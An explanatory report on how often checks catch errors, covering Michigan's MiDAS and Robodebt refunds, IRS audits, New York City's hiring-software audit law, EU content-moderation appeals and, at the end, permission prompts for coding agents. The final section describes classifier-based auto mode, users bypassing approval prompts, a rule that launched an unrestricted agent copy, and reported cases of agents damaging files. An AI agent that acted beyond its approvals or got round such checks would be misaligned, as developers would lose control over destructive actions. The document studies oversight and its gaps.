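Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone after 22 months, but took another two years to finish reviewing those findings. Much of the pressure came from outside the appeals process. The auditor published its criticisms in 2016, and US Rep. Sander Levin pushed for a full review. Several residents also sued, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The state was still refunding more than $20.8 million in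 August 2017, when the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced the end of the review.

A refund does not compensate people for years without the money. In *Bauserman*, people whom MiDAS had accused sought damages for the violation of their right to due process. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Supplemental Brief* (2021) argued against damages, partly on the ground that other remedies could meaningfully address such injuries. The Michigan Supreme Court issued its opinion, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), more than a year later.

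Australia took longer at almost every stage. After the government accepted in November 2019 that averaging was legally insufficient, its benefits agency kept accepting repayments from more than 123,500 people, according to HR Career's *Robo-remediation lingers*. In May 2020, after further legal advice, the government announced refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants on 23 June 2026. An earlier settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered.

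## Audits of tax returns and of hiring software

The people Robodebt wrongly charged had to notice the error and contest it themselves. Tax authorities choose which returns to audit, so nobody has to complain first. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, publishes how many returns it audits, and it audits some at random to estimate how much it misses. New York City also relies on audits to check software that screens job applicants. But nobody knows how many employers need such an audit, and the city has depended mostly on applicants to report employers that lack one.

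### How many returns the IRS audits

The IRS audits a small share of tax returns, but a much larger share of those from people with very high incomes. The first three figures below come from *Compliance presence*, part of the IRS's annual Data Book, and the last comes from the Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?*

| Returns for tax year 2021 | Share audited | About one in |
|---|---|---|
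| Individuals with total positive income of $10 million or more | 6.6% | 15 |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% | 26 |
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% | 110 |
| Most types of return | 0.1% to 0.4% | 250 to 1,000 |

Total positive income adds up a person's sources of income without subtracting losses. Tax year 2021 is the latest for which the time limit on audits has generally passed, so the share of returns audited for later years can still rise. Brotman Law's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a tax firm's compilation of official figures, gives an audit rate of 0.36%, or about one in 280, for all individual returns from 2015 to 2023.

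The IRS calls these shares "coverage", but they are usage rates in the sense used for the other checks, because they count correct returns as well as wrong ones. Coverage in the stricter sense is nearly complete for people who file, since the IRS can audit any return. People who don't file have no return to audit. The IRS identifies some of them, and works out what they owe, from forms that employers and banks send in. It closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal year 2025.

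The trigger rate is probably well above the usage rate, because the IRS looks for returns that are likely to be wrong. According to the Tax Policy Center, it selects returns using rules and algorithms, information from third parties, signs of suspicious transactions, and links to other taxpayers under audit. The published audit rates don't measure how much this selection helps.

The IRS also has a separate programme that compares tax returns with what employers and other payers reported, and contacts people when the two disagree. It closed 987,460 of these cases in fiscal year 2025, almost twice the 497,621 audits. The cases averaged about $6,000 in additional assessments, compared with about $54,000 in recommended tax per audit. Matching works well for wages, which employers report separately, but a plumber's cash income usually appears only on the plumber's own return.

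Audits, matching and the cases against non-filers together produced almost $35.7 billion in recommended or assessed tax that year. The Tax Policy Center puts the tax gap, the difference between what people owe for a year and what they pay on time, at about $600 billion. The amount produced was therefore about 6% of the gap. This is only a crude catch rate by dollar value, because the cases closed in one year concern several tax years and some taxpayers will successfully dispute what auditors recommend. The gap also includes tax that people reported correctly but paid late, which auditors did not need to discover.

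### What random audits add

The tax gap can't be calculated from ordinary audits alone, because they mostly show how often the IRS finds errors in returns it already suspected. The overturn rate among appealed insurance denials is limited in the same way, since it covers only the denials that people chose to appeal. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample of returns under its National Research Program.

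A hypothetical tax office with a million returns shows how random audits can estimate how many errors targeted audits miss. The office audits the 4,000 most suspicious returns and finds errors in 3,200. It also audits 2,000 returns chosen at random from the full million and finds errors in 300, which suggests that about 15% of all returns, or 150,000, contain an error (95% interval 13.4% to 16.6%). The targeted audits therefore caught about 2% of the returns with errors, even though 80% of the returns they examined had one.

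The office audited 0.4% of all returns but about 2% of the wrong ones, so it was roughly five times as likely to audit a wrong return as an average one. If it had doubled the number of ordinary audits with the same success rate, it would still have missed nearly 96% of the wrong returns.

Most random audits burden people who made no error, as happened to 1,700 of the 2,000 taxpayers in the example. But they also uncover errors that the office's selection rules would have missed. The IRS uses the results to update the formulas that score returns for ordinary audits, so random audits can improve the trigger rate as well as measure it.

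### Errors that the auditors miss

A random audit finds only what the examiner can detect. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection controlled estimation, which uses differences between examiners to estimate how much they overlook. The IRS has used it in estimating the tax gap.

Suppose the invented office split its 2,000 random returns by lot between two equal groups of examiners. The first group found errors in 18% of its returns and the second in 12%. Because the split was random, both halves should contain about the same number of wrong returns, so the second group probably missed at least a third of the wrong returns in its half. If the first group missed nothing, the true error rate is 18% rather than 15%. The office should then multiply its estimate by 1.2, which gives 180,000 wrong returns and lowers the share that ordinary audits found from 2.1% to 1.8%. Real tax offices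 don't assign returns by lot, so the actual method also has to adjust for differences between the returns.

Comparing examiners relies on a weak assumption, that the best ones find everything. If all examiners lack the same information, comparing them cannot show what they all missed. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues, 2021) compared random audits with other IRS data and found that the audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that the top 1% leave more than 20% of their true income unreported, including six percentage points from sophisticated evasion that random audits did not detect.

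In their model, concealing income well costs money, and people who expect an audit have more reason to pay for it. A high audit rate among top earners may therefore move some evasion into forms that auditors can't see, which lowers the correction rate even though the usage rate is high.

Few other fields make any correction of this kind, and the inspector general's estimate of wrongful insurance denials doesn't include one.

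### Whether rare audits deter

Audits can also prevent errors in unaudited returns if fear of an audit makes people report honestly. The catch rate doesn't include this benefit because it counts only errors that people made. A rarely used check might therefore do more good than its record of corrections shows.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known test, which was run with the Danish tax authority on over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year, before people filed, it sent letters to randomly chosen people from both halves. Some letters said the recipient would be audited, and others said that half of the recipients would be.

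Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, but neither had an effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority. In the first round of audits, evasion was close to zero for income reported by third parties and substantial for the rest. People can't easily hide wages that the authority already knows about, so there was probably almost no evasion for the threat of an audit to reduce.

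In an earlier American experiment, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*) told 1,724 randomly selected Minnesota taxpayers that the state would closely examine their next returns. People with low and middle incomes paid more tax than a comparison group, especially if they had business or farm income. But people with high incomes reported owing less. Possibly they and their advisers now expected to negotiate and treated the return as an opening offer.

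Both experiments tested a specific warning to a particular person. They show that some people respond when an audit becomes likely, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of a background audit rate of 0.4% or lower. At that rate, someone who hides $1,000 of tax, and would have to repay it with a 20% penalty if audited, would lose less than $5 on average. If people acted only on that calculation, nearly everyone who could evade tax would. Many people presumably overestimate the chance of an audit or have other reasons to be honest.

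Deterrence also works only on people who could choose to avoid the error and who would suffer if the check found it, so it has little effect on honest mistakes. A safety argument that relies on deterrence needs evidence that behaviour changed, such as the difference between the two Danish groups.

### What New York City requires of hiring software

Many employers use software to rank or reject applicants before a person reads their applications. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of such software. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning or similar statistical methods and substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion.

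The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough.

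The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women on to an interview, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

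The bias audit and the city's enforcement are separate later checks. The audit tests the software for unfair results, and the city looks for employers that skipped the audit or the notice. If the city's enforcement fails, employers can skip the audit at little risk.

### Why applicants rarely complain

The city relied on complaints to find breaches. In September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, it told Columbia News Service, a student-run news outlet, that it had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports two complaints in the first two years.

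The most serious breach is for an employer to give applicants no notice that it uses the software. This also hides the breach, because applicants are supposed to learn about the software from that notice. Without it, they see only a rejection or hear nothing, as most unsuccessful applicants do anyway. A patient who loses an insurance claim at least receives a denial.

Even a lawful notice may not give applicants enough information to complain. DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool in a complaint, but the notice only has to disclose that the employer uses one and what it assesses. Applicants can't take an employer to court under this law. They would have to persuade the city to act, would receive none of the fines, and have some reason to worry about annoying a possible employer.

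A Connecticut law will close part of this gap. From October 2027, it will require notices to include the tool's trade name, the sources of its data and a contact at the employer, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That should make it easier for people who receive a notice to complain, but it won't help those whose employer sends none. Connecticut also does not require a bias audit.

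### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Employers must publish their audits, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a large-scale attempt to find offenders by checking employers' websites. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

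They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

These figures are not compliance rates, because the researchers couldn't tell which employers the law applied to. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different legal duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it decided. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

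*Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations for finding nothing. Some are innocent, such as that the employer uses no such tool or sends its notices by email. Others would be breaches, such as that the employer has never heard of the law, or paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. The employer may also have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look.

If the law applied to all 14 employers that posted an audit, the compliance rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It would be 100% if the law applied only to those 14, about 10% if it applied to half of the 267 employers in the sample, and 5% if it applied to all of them. Columbia News Service quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who read the small number of posted audits as a sign of low compliance. That is a reasonable guess given how common such software is, but the website searches can't confirm it. The sample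 also came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses well.

The published audits are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors in a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then chose not to publish the audit. The researchers found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but they could not establish why.

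An employer's lawyers could easily prefer not to publish audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, and a fine was unlikely because there were almost no complaints. A published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the fine.

The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. A count of complaints would miss this kind of deterrence. But one employer's answer is much weaker evidence than the Danish experiment, and the law was not assigned to cities at random.

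### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, to test how it handled complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. According to RiskTemplate, three of the 12 calls reached DCWP, eight went to the state labour department, and in one the caller was told to complain to the employer.

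With only twelve calls, the true share that got through could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Even so, bad routing can't explain why there were so few complaints. If a quarter of complainants reached DCWP, two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts in two years. If only 5% did, they would imply about 40, which is still few in a city with millions of workers. Most potential complaints must have been lost earlier, because people didn't know about the software or the law, or didn't think complaining was worthwhile.

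The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Because the violations are unproven and a company could have more than one, the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

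If all 17 were real and included DCWP's one finding, DCWP recognised about 6% of the problems it reviewed. Since only 25% of test calls got through, the combined catch rate would be about 1.5%, even if every wronged applicant rang the hotline. This figure is only an illustration, because a complaint about a missing notice should be easier to assess than a flaw in an auditor's statistics. Still, it suggests that better call routing alone would achieve little.

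According to DLA Piper, DCWP staff neither followed the agency's own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the rules. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had told the City Council in June that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said that there had not been many complaints and described an "education-first approach".

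The comparison covered only companies that had made at least some effort to comply, since researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 as having published a bias audit. Neither review could therefore have detected an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's view fits better with what the agency did, since it reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints. However, reading published audits is much easier than finding out what software is used by an employer that discloses nothing.

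### What the city has done since

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, staff training, more use of the technology office, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate.

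The agency rejected the proposals that would have told it the most about the violations it was missing. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The first reason is understandable, but the second is weak because most test complaints never reached the agency and its own reviewers missed most of the problems that the state auditors found.

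The agency's circumstances improved in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May, Levine told the City Council that the agency had an authorised staff of 561, the largest in its history, though only 409 of those posts were filled (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed cases against delivery apps, employment agencies, restaurants and other businesses, but none under Local Law 144.

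By August, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* listed three breaches that people could report: a missing bias audit, a missing summary of its results and a missing notice. It linked to an online complaint form that doesn't require an account, so applicants can complain without calling the hotline. The page still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The Washington Legal Foundation wrote in August that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the recommendations, and that structured reviews were often the only way to detect breaches.

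Signs of interest grew stronger in the autumn. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out around the start of October, emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says that algorithmic decision-making is among the commissioner's early priorities and that the agency has a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city asks.

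In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. To learn how many breaches its complaint system misses, the city would also need to select employers at random, including those that have published nothing, and find out what software they use and how much weight they give it.

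## Appeals against social media moderation in the European Union

A job applicant in New York may never learn that software had a part in a rejection, but a social media platform in the European Union must tell users when it removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Users can appeal these decisions and do so millions of times a year, and platforms often reverse them. When a platform wrongly leaves up a post that breaks the rules, the error is much harder to correct by appeal, because the platform has no decision to announce and often nobody to tell.

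### From a removed post to an outside review

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, sets out three steps. First, a platform that removes or restricts something must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the statement must give the reason and cite the law or the platform rule behind it. Anonymised statements also go into a public database.

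Next, the user can complain to the platform for free, and the platform must reconsider its decision. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. The researcher Paddy Leerssen told Tech Policy Press (2025) that these bodies' decisions are in effect advice that the platform doesn't have to follow.

Platforms' statements of reasons are often poor. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that most of the complaints it received were about inadequate reasons for platforms' decisions and reporting systems that were hard to use. A user who can't tell which rule a post broke will struggle to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. The appeal process may also have faults. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according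 to EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU’s internet transparency rules* (2025).

### How often users appeal

*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves over the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These figures don't include the number of decisions that users didn't appeal, which is needed to calculate how often users appeal.

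The platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, the first in a common format, make the calculation possible. The table's figures for complaints come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and those for moderation measures come from Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*.

| July to December 2025, EU | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
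| Moderation measures | 259 million | 228 million | 78 million |
| Internal complaints | 15.4 million | 15.3 million | 7.0 million |
| Usage rate | 6.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Share of complaints that led to a reversal | 46% | 36% | 10% |
| Reversals as a share of all measures | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.9% |

These usage rates are many times the 0.3% rate at which patients appealed denied claims on HealthCare.gov, presumably because complaining in an app takes little effort.

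The table covers measures that platforms took under their own terms, without an official order or a formal notice of illegal content. These make up nearly all moderation on these services. Some of the complaints came from people who had reported a post and disagreed when the platform left it up, so the usage rate among people whose own content was restricted is somewhat lower.

The number of measures is uncertain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the platforms' reports with the Commission's database, which should describe the same activity. TikTok had filed only 169 million statements of reasons in the database, and YouTube only 52 million. Dividing by those numbers instead would raise TikTok's usage rate to 9.1% and YouTube's to 13.5%, but would barely change the rate for Facebook and Instagram.

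The definitions for Snapchat match too poorly to give a useful complaint rate. Its owner, Snap, issued a second version of its report, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), in April. Maynard gives 11.3 million measures, Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million, and the database holds 2.5 million statements. Snapchat's 131,000 complaints could therefore be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.3% of its decisions.

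Even where the counts agree, a "measure" can mean deleting a post, showing it to fewer people, putting an age limit on it or closing the whole account. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed roughly 112 million pieces of content in those six months, so many of its 259 million measures were of other kinds. Users are likely to notice losing an account, but may not care, or even realise, that fewer people are seeing one of their videos.

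Totals for all large platforms mix even more varied decisions. Google Shopping took 2.2 billion measures in the half-year, about half of the total for the 24 services that Maynard lists. It received complaints about 0.1% of them and reversed 90% of the decisions complained about. Some merchants may have corrected their listings before they complained, much as doctors send insurers a missing document with an appeal. A usage rate for all the services together would reflect decisions about product listings more than decisions about speech.

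### What a high reversal rate means

TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about. This may mean that appeals work, since millions of users got a decision changed and TikTok's reviewers were evidently willing to admit mistakes. But if nearly half of the challenged decisions were wrong, some of the 94% that nobody challenged were probably wrong too, and those errors remain uncorrected.

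Both readings can be true, and which matters more depends on how many errors go unchallenged. Like the overturn rates for insurance denials, the reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, although Maynard describes it as "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a better measure of how often it removes content by mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted against and has people judge again whether each item broke the rules. Sometimes two people judge the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide, and concludes that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction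 in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts the total at about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

*False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how Meta estimates the number of mistaken removals, using separate error rates for different kinds of violation. An overall rate can hide a much higher error rate in a small category. Suppose a platform removes 300 million posts as spam, 3% of them wrongly, and 8 million for inciting violence, 25% of them wrongly. The overall error rate is 3.6%, which would suggest about 290,000 mistakes among the incitement removals, when there were actually 2 million. Political speech may well fall into such a category.

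Meta's samples also allow a rough estimate of what share of errors its complaints system catches. If one in ten of its 228 million measures in the EU was wrong, there were about 23 million errors. Meta reversed about 5.5 million measures after complaints, equal to 24% of those errors. However, Meta's DSA reports give a higher precision for its automated moderation, 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram. If those rates applied to all its measures, there were about 8.5 million errors, and the reversals equal 64% of them.

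These two estimates are far apart because Meta's samples cover most of its enforcement worldwide, while its DSA figures cover automated systems in the EU. Both estimates assume that every reversal corrected an error, which probably overstates the catch rate. Even on the more favourable figures, about 3 million wrongful measures went uncorrected in half a year.

Another limitation of Meta's samples is that the company is reviewing its own decisions, whereas the inspector general's reviewers had no stake in whether the insurance denials were right. The error rate can also change quickly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

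TikTok's error figure is harder to interpret. The company told the EU that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", which implies that 2.4% were wrong, but it reversed 2.8% of all its measures after complaints. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and removed 175.3 million, a ratio of 4.8%.

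The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as TikTok's human moderators making more mistakes than its software, or its reviewers restoring some posts that did break the rules. But TikTok may also have counted a decision as correct if nobody successfully appealed it, in which case the 97.6% would partly reflect how rarely people appeal. X openly took a similar approach in an older report, using the numbers of appeals and successful appeals to represent its possible error rate, a method that would show no errors if users never appealed.

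Many errors can also go uncorrected when the reversal rate is low. YouTube reversed 10% of the decisions that users complained about, but it reported a precision of 86% for automated moderation of user content. If that precision held for all 30 million measures it took against user content, about 4.1 million of them were wrong. YouTube reversed about 670,000 measures of all kinds, including those against advertisements, so complaints led it to correct at most one in six of those errors. Its accuracy figures contain some very odd values, so this estimate may be badly off.

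The DSA lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints. YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in the half-year, more than one for every five complaints it received. YouTube may receive unusually many unfounded complaints, which would also explain its low reversal rate. But if its reviewers are too strict, it will have suspended some people whose complaints were valid.

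### Appeals Centre Europe

Very few disputes go beyond the platform. The large platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 internal complaints they had rejected.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the bodies that hear these disputes. It started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust; Meta created the board to review its moderation. The centre decides whether a platform followed its own rules, at no charge to users. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible for review.

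| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned, of those | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | About 590 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | About 2,160 | 63% | About 1,100 |

When the centre saw the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions.

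Users won 88% of the time if default decisions are counted as wins. Maynard reports a similar figure, 85.5%, for all out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025. Default decisions probably account for much of that too, in which case the figure reflects missing files more than the quality of moderation. The 59% figure isn't a general error rate either.

The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. In between, it began to accept disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts, so the increase doesn't show that moderation got worse.

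### Why so few suspended users got a full review

The centre began taking disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by the end of March 2026, of which just over 5,000 were eligible. The centre does not handle some subjects, such as hacked accounts and impersonation, and it cannot proceed if a user gives too little information or the suspension happened more than six months earlier.

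Most of the remaining cases failed because the platform didn't supply the evidence. To review a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find it, even when the user had provided all the details the platforms had agreed they needed. Sometimes they sent only the user's profile text, which was little help. In other cases they argued, wrongly in the centre's view, that the DSA's appeal right doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*).

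The centre fully reviewed fewer than 150 cases, about 1% of the requests and 3% of the eligible ones. Users had learned of the decision, found an outside body and filed a dispute, which triggered the check. For most eligible requests, the check then failed because it depended on evidence held by the company whose decision was in question. The 35% overturn rate is also hard to interpret, because platforms may have found it easier to produce the offending post when the suspension was well founded.

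A default decision is formally in the user's favour, but the platform can ignore it. The centre says platforms still don't consistently report whether they carry out its decisions, and it hears from frustrated users every week. Counting every default decision as a correction would make the correction rate for eligible suspension disputes look close to 100%, even though nobody outside the platforms knows how many people got their accounts back.

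### Harmful content that stays up

Moderators can take down a post that was within the rules (wrongful removal) or leave up one that broke them (wrongful inaction). The DSA lets people appeal against both kinds of mistake, but they are more likely to appeal against one than the other.

The author of a removed post receives a notice and has a personal reason to object. When a harmful post stays up, someone other than its author has to see it, recognise that it breaks a rule and report it. If the platform rejects the report, that person has to challenge the decision and then perhaps go to an outside body, usually for no personal gain.

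Facebook's own figures suggest that its software fails to act on violating content far more often than it acts on content wrongly. Facebook reported a precision of 96%, meaning that 96 of every 100 items its automated systems acted on broke the rules, and a recall of 52%, meaning that the systems caught 52% of the violating items. If those 96 items were 52% of the total, there were about 185 violating items, and the systems missed 89 of them. The systems therefore missed 89 violating items for every four items they acted on wrongly, although human moderators or user reports may have caught some of the missed items later.

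Facebook's reported accuracy, the share of all its automated judgements that were right, still rounds to 100% because nearly all posts are harmless and leaving a harmless post alone counts as a correct judgement.

Meta also samples content to estimate how common violations are, which can reveal posts that nobody reported. By this measure, violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025. On Instagram, nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

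On some platforms, people who report content hardly ever appeal. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, received 153 appeals labelled as coming from reporters in the second half of 2025. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* classes 144 of these as invalid because they did not concern a decision on an earlier report. Of the nine valid appeals, one succeeded.

Appeals Centre Europe received far more disputes about content left up, largely because organisations filed them in bulk. Three groups that campaign against hate speech or promote media literacy, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases in which the centre saw the content, and the centre sided with them in 68% of those cases. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, which were mostly about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed.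 After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time of its report and found that the comments in all 20 broke Meta's rules.

The organisations picked these posts because they believed the posts broke the rules, but the results show that trained people can find many clear violations that platforms have left up. The trigger rate may depend on whether such a group exists and has funding, especially in smaller languages.

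Winning an appeal rarely got the posts removed. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. For the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply, and in the vast majority of these cases the content is still online.

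## Human approval of actions by coding agents

A coding agent, which uses an AI model to write software and run commands on a developer's computer, can ask for permission before it acts, whereas a social media user can appeal only after the platform has acted. The developer can reject a harmful action in advance, so nobody has to undo it, and the request appears without anyone having to notice a mistake or complain. How well this check works therefore depends mostly on whether developers leave the requests switched on and recognise the dangerous ones.

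### Permission prompts and how users avoid them

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the developer approves or rejects each one. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual mode with "auto mode" as the default. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

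Developers who stay in manual mode can see fewer prompts by telling the agent not to ask again about a type of command, writing rules that always allow certain commands, or starting a session in a mode that bypasses nearly all prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every shell command, because a Python program, for example, can run almost any other command.

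Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, do much the same. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, they can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

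People create some of these rules out of impatience. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small study of 16 people who use AI agents. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. If a developer clicks "don't ask again" to save time, the check may cover fewer actions for months.

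*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. We can't tell from these reports how often prompts prevent damage, because a developer who rejects a bad command usually has nothing to report.

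### What a 97% approval rate shows

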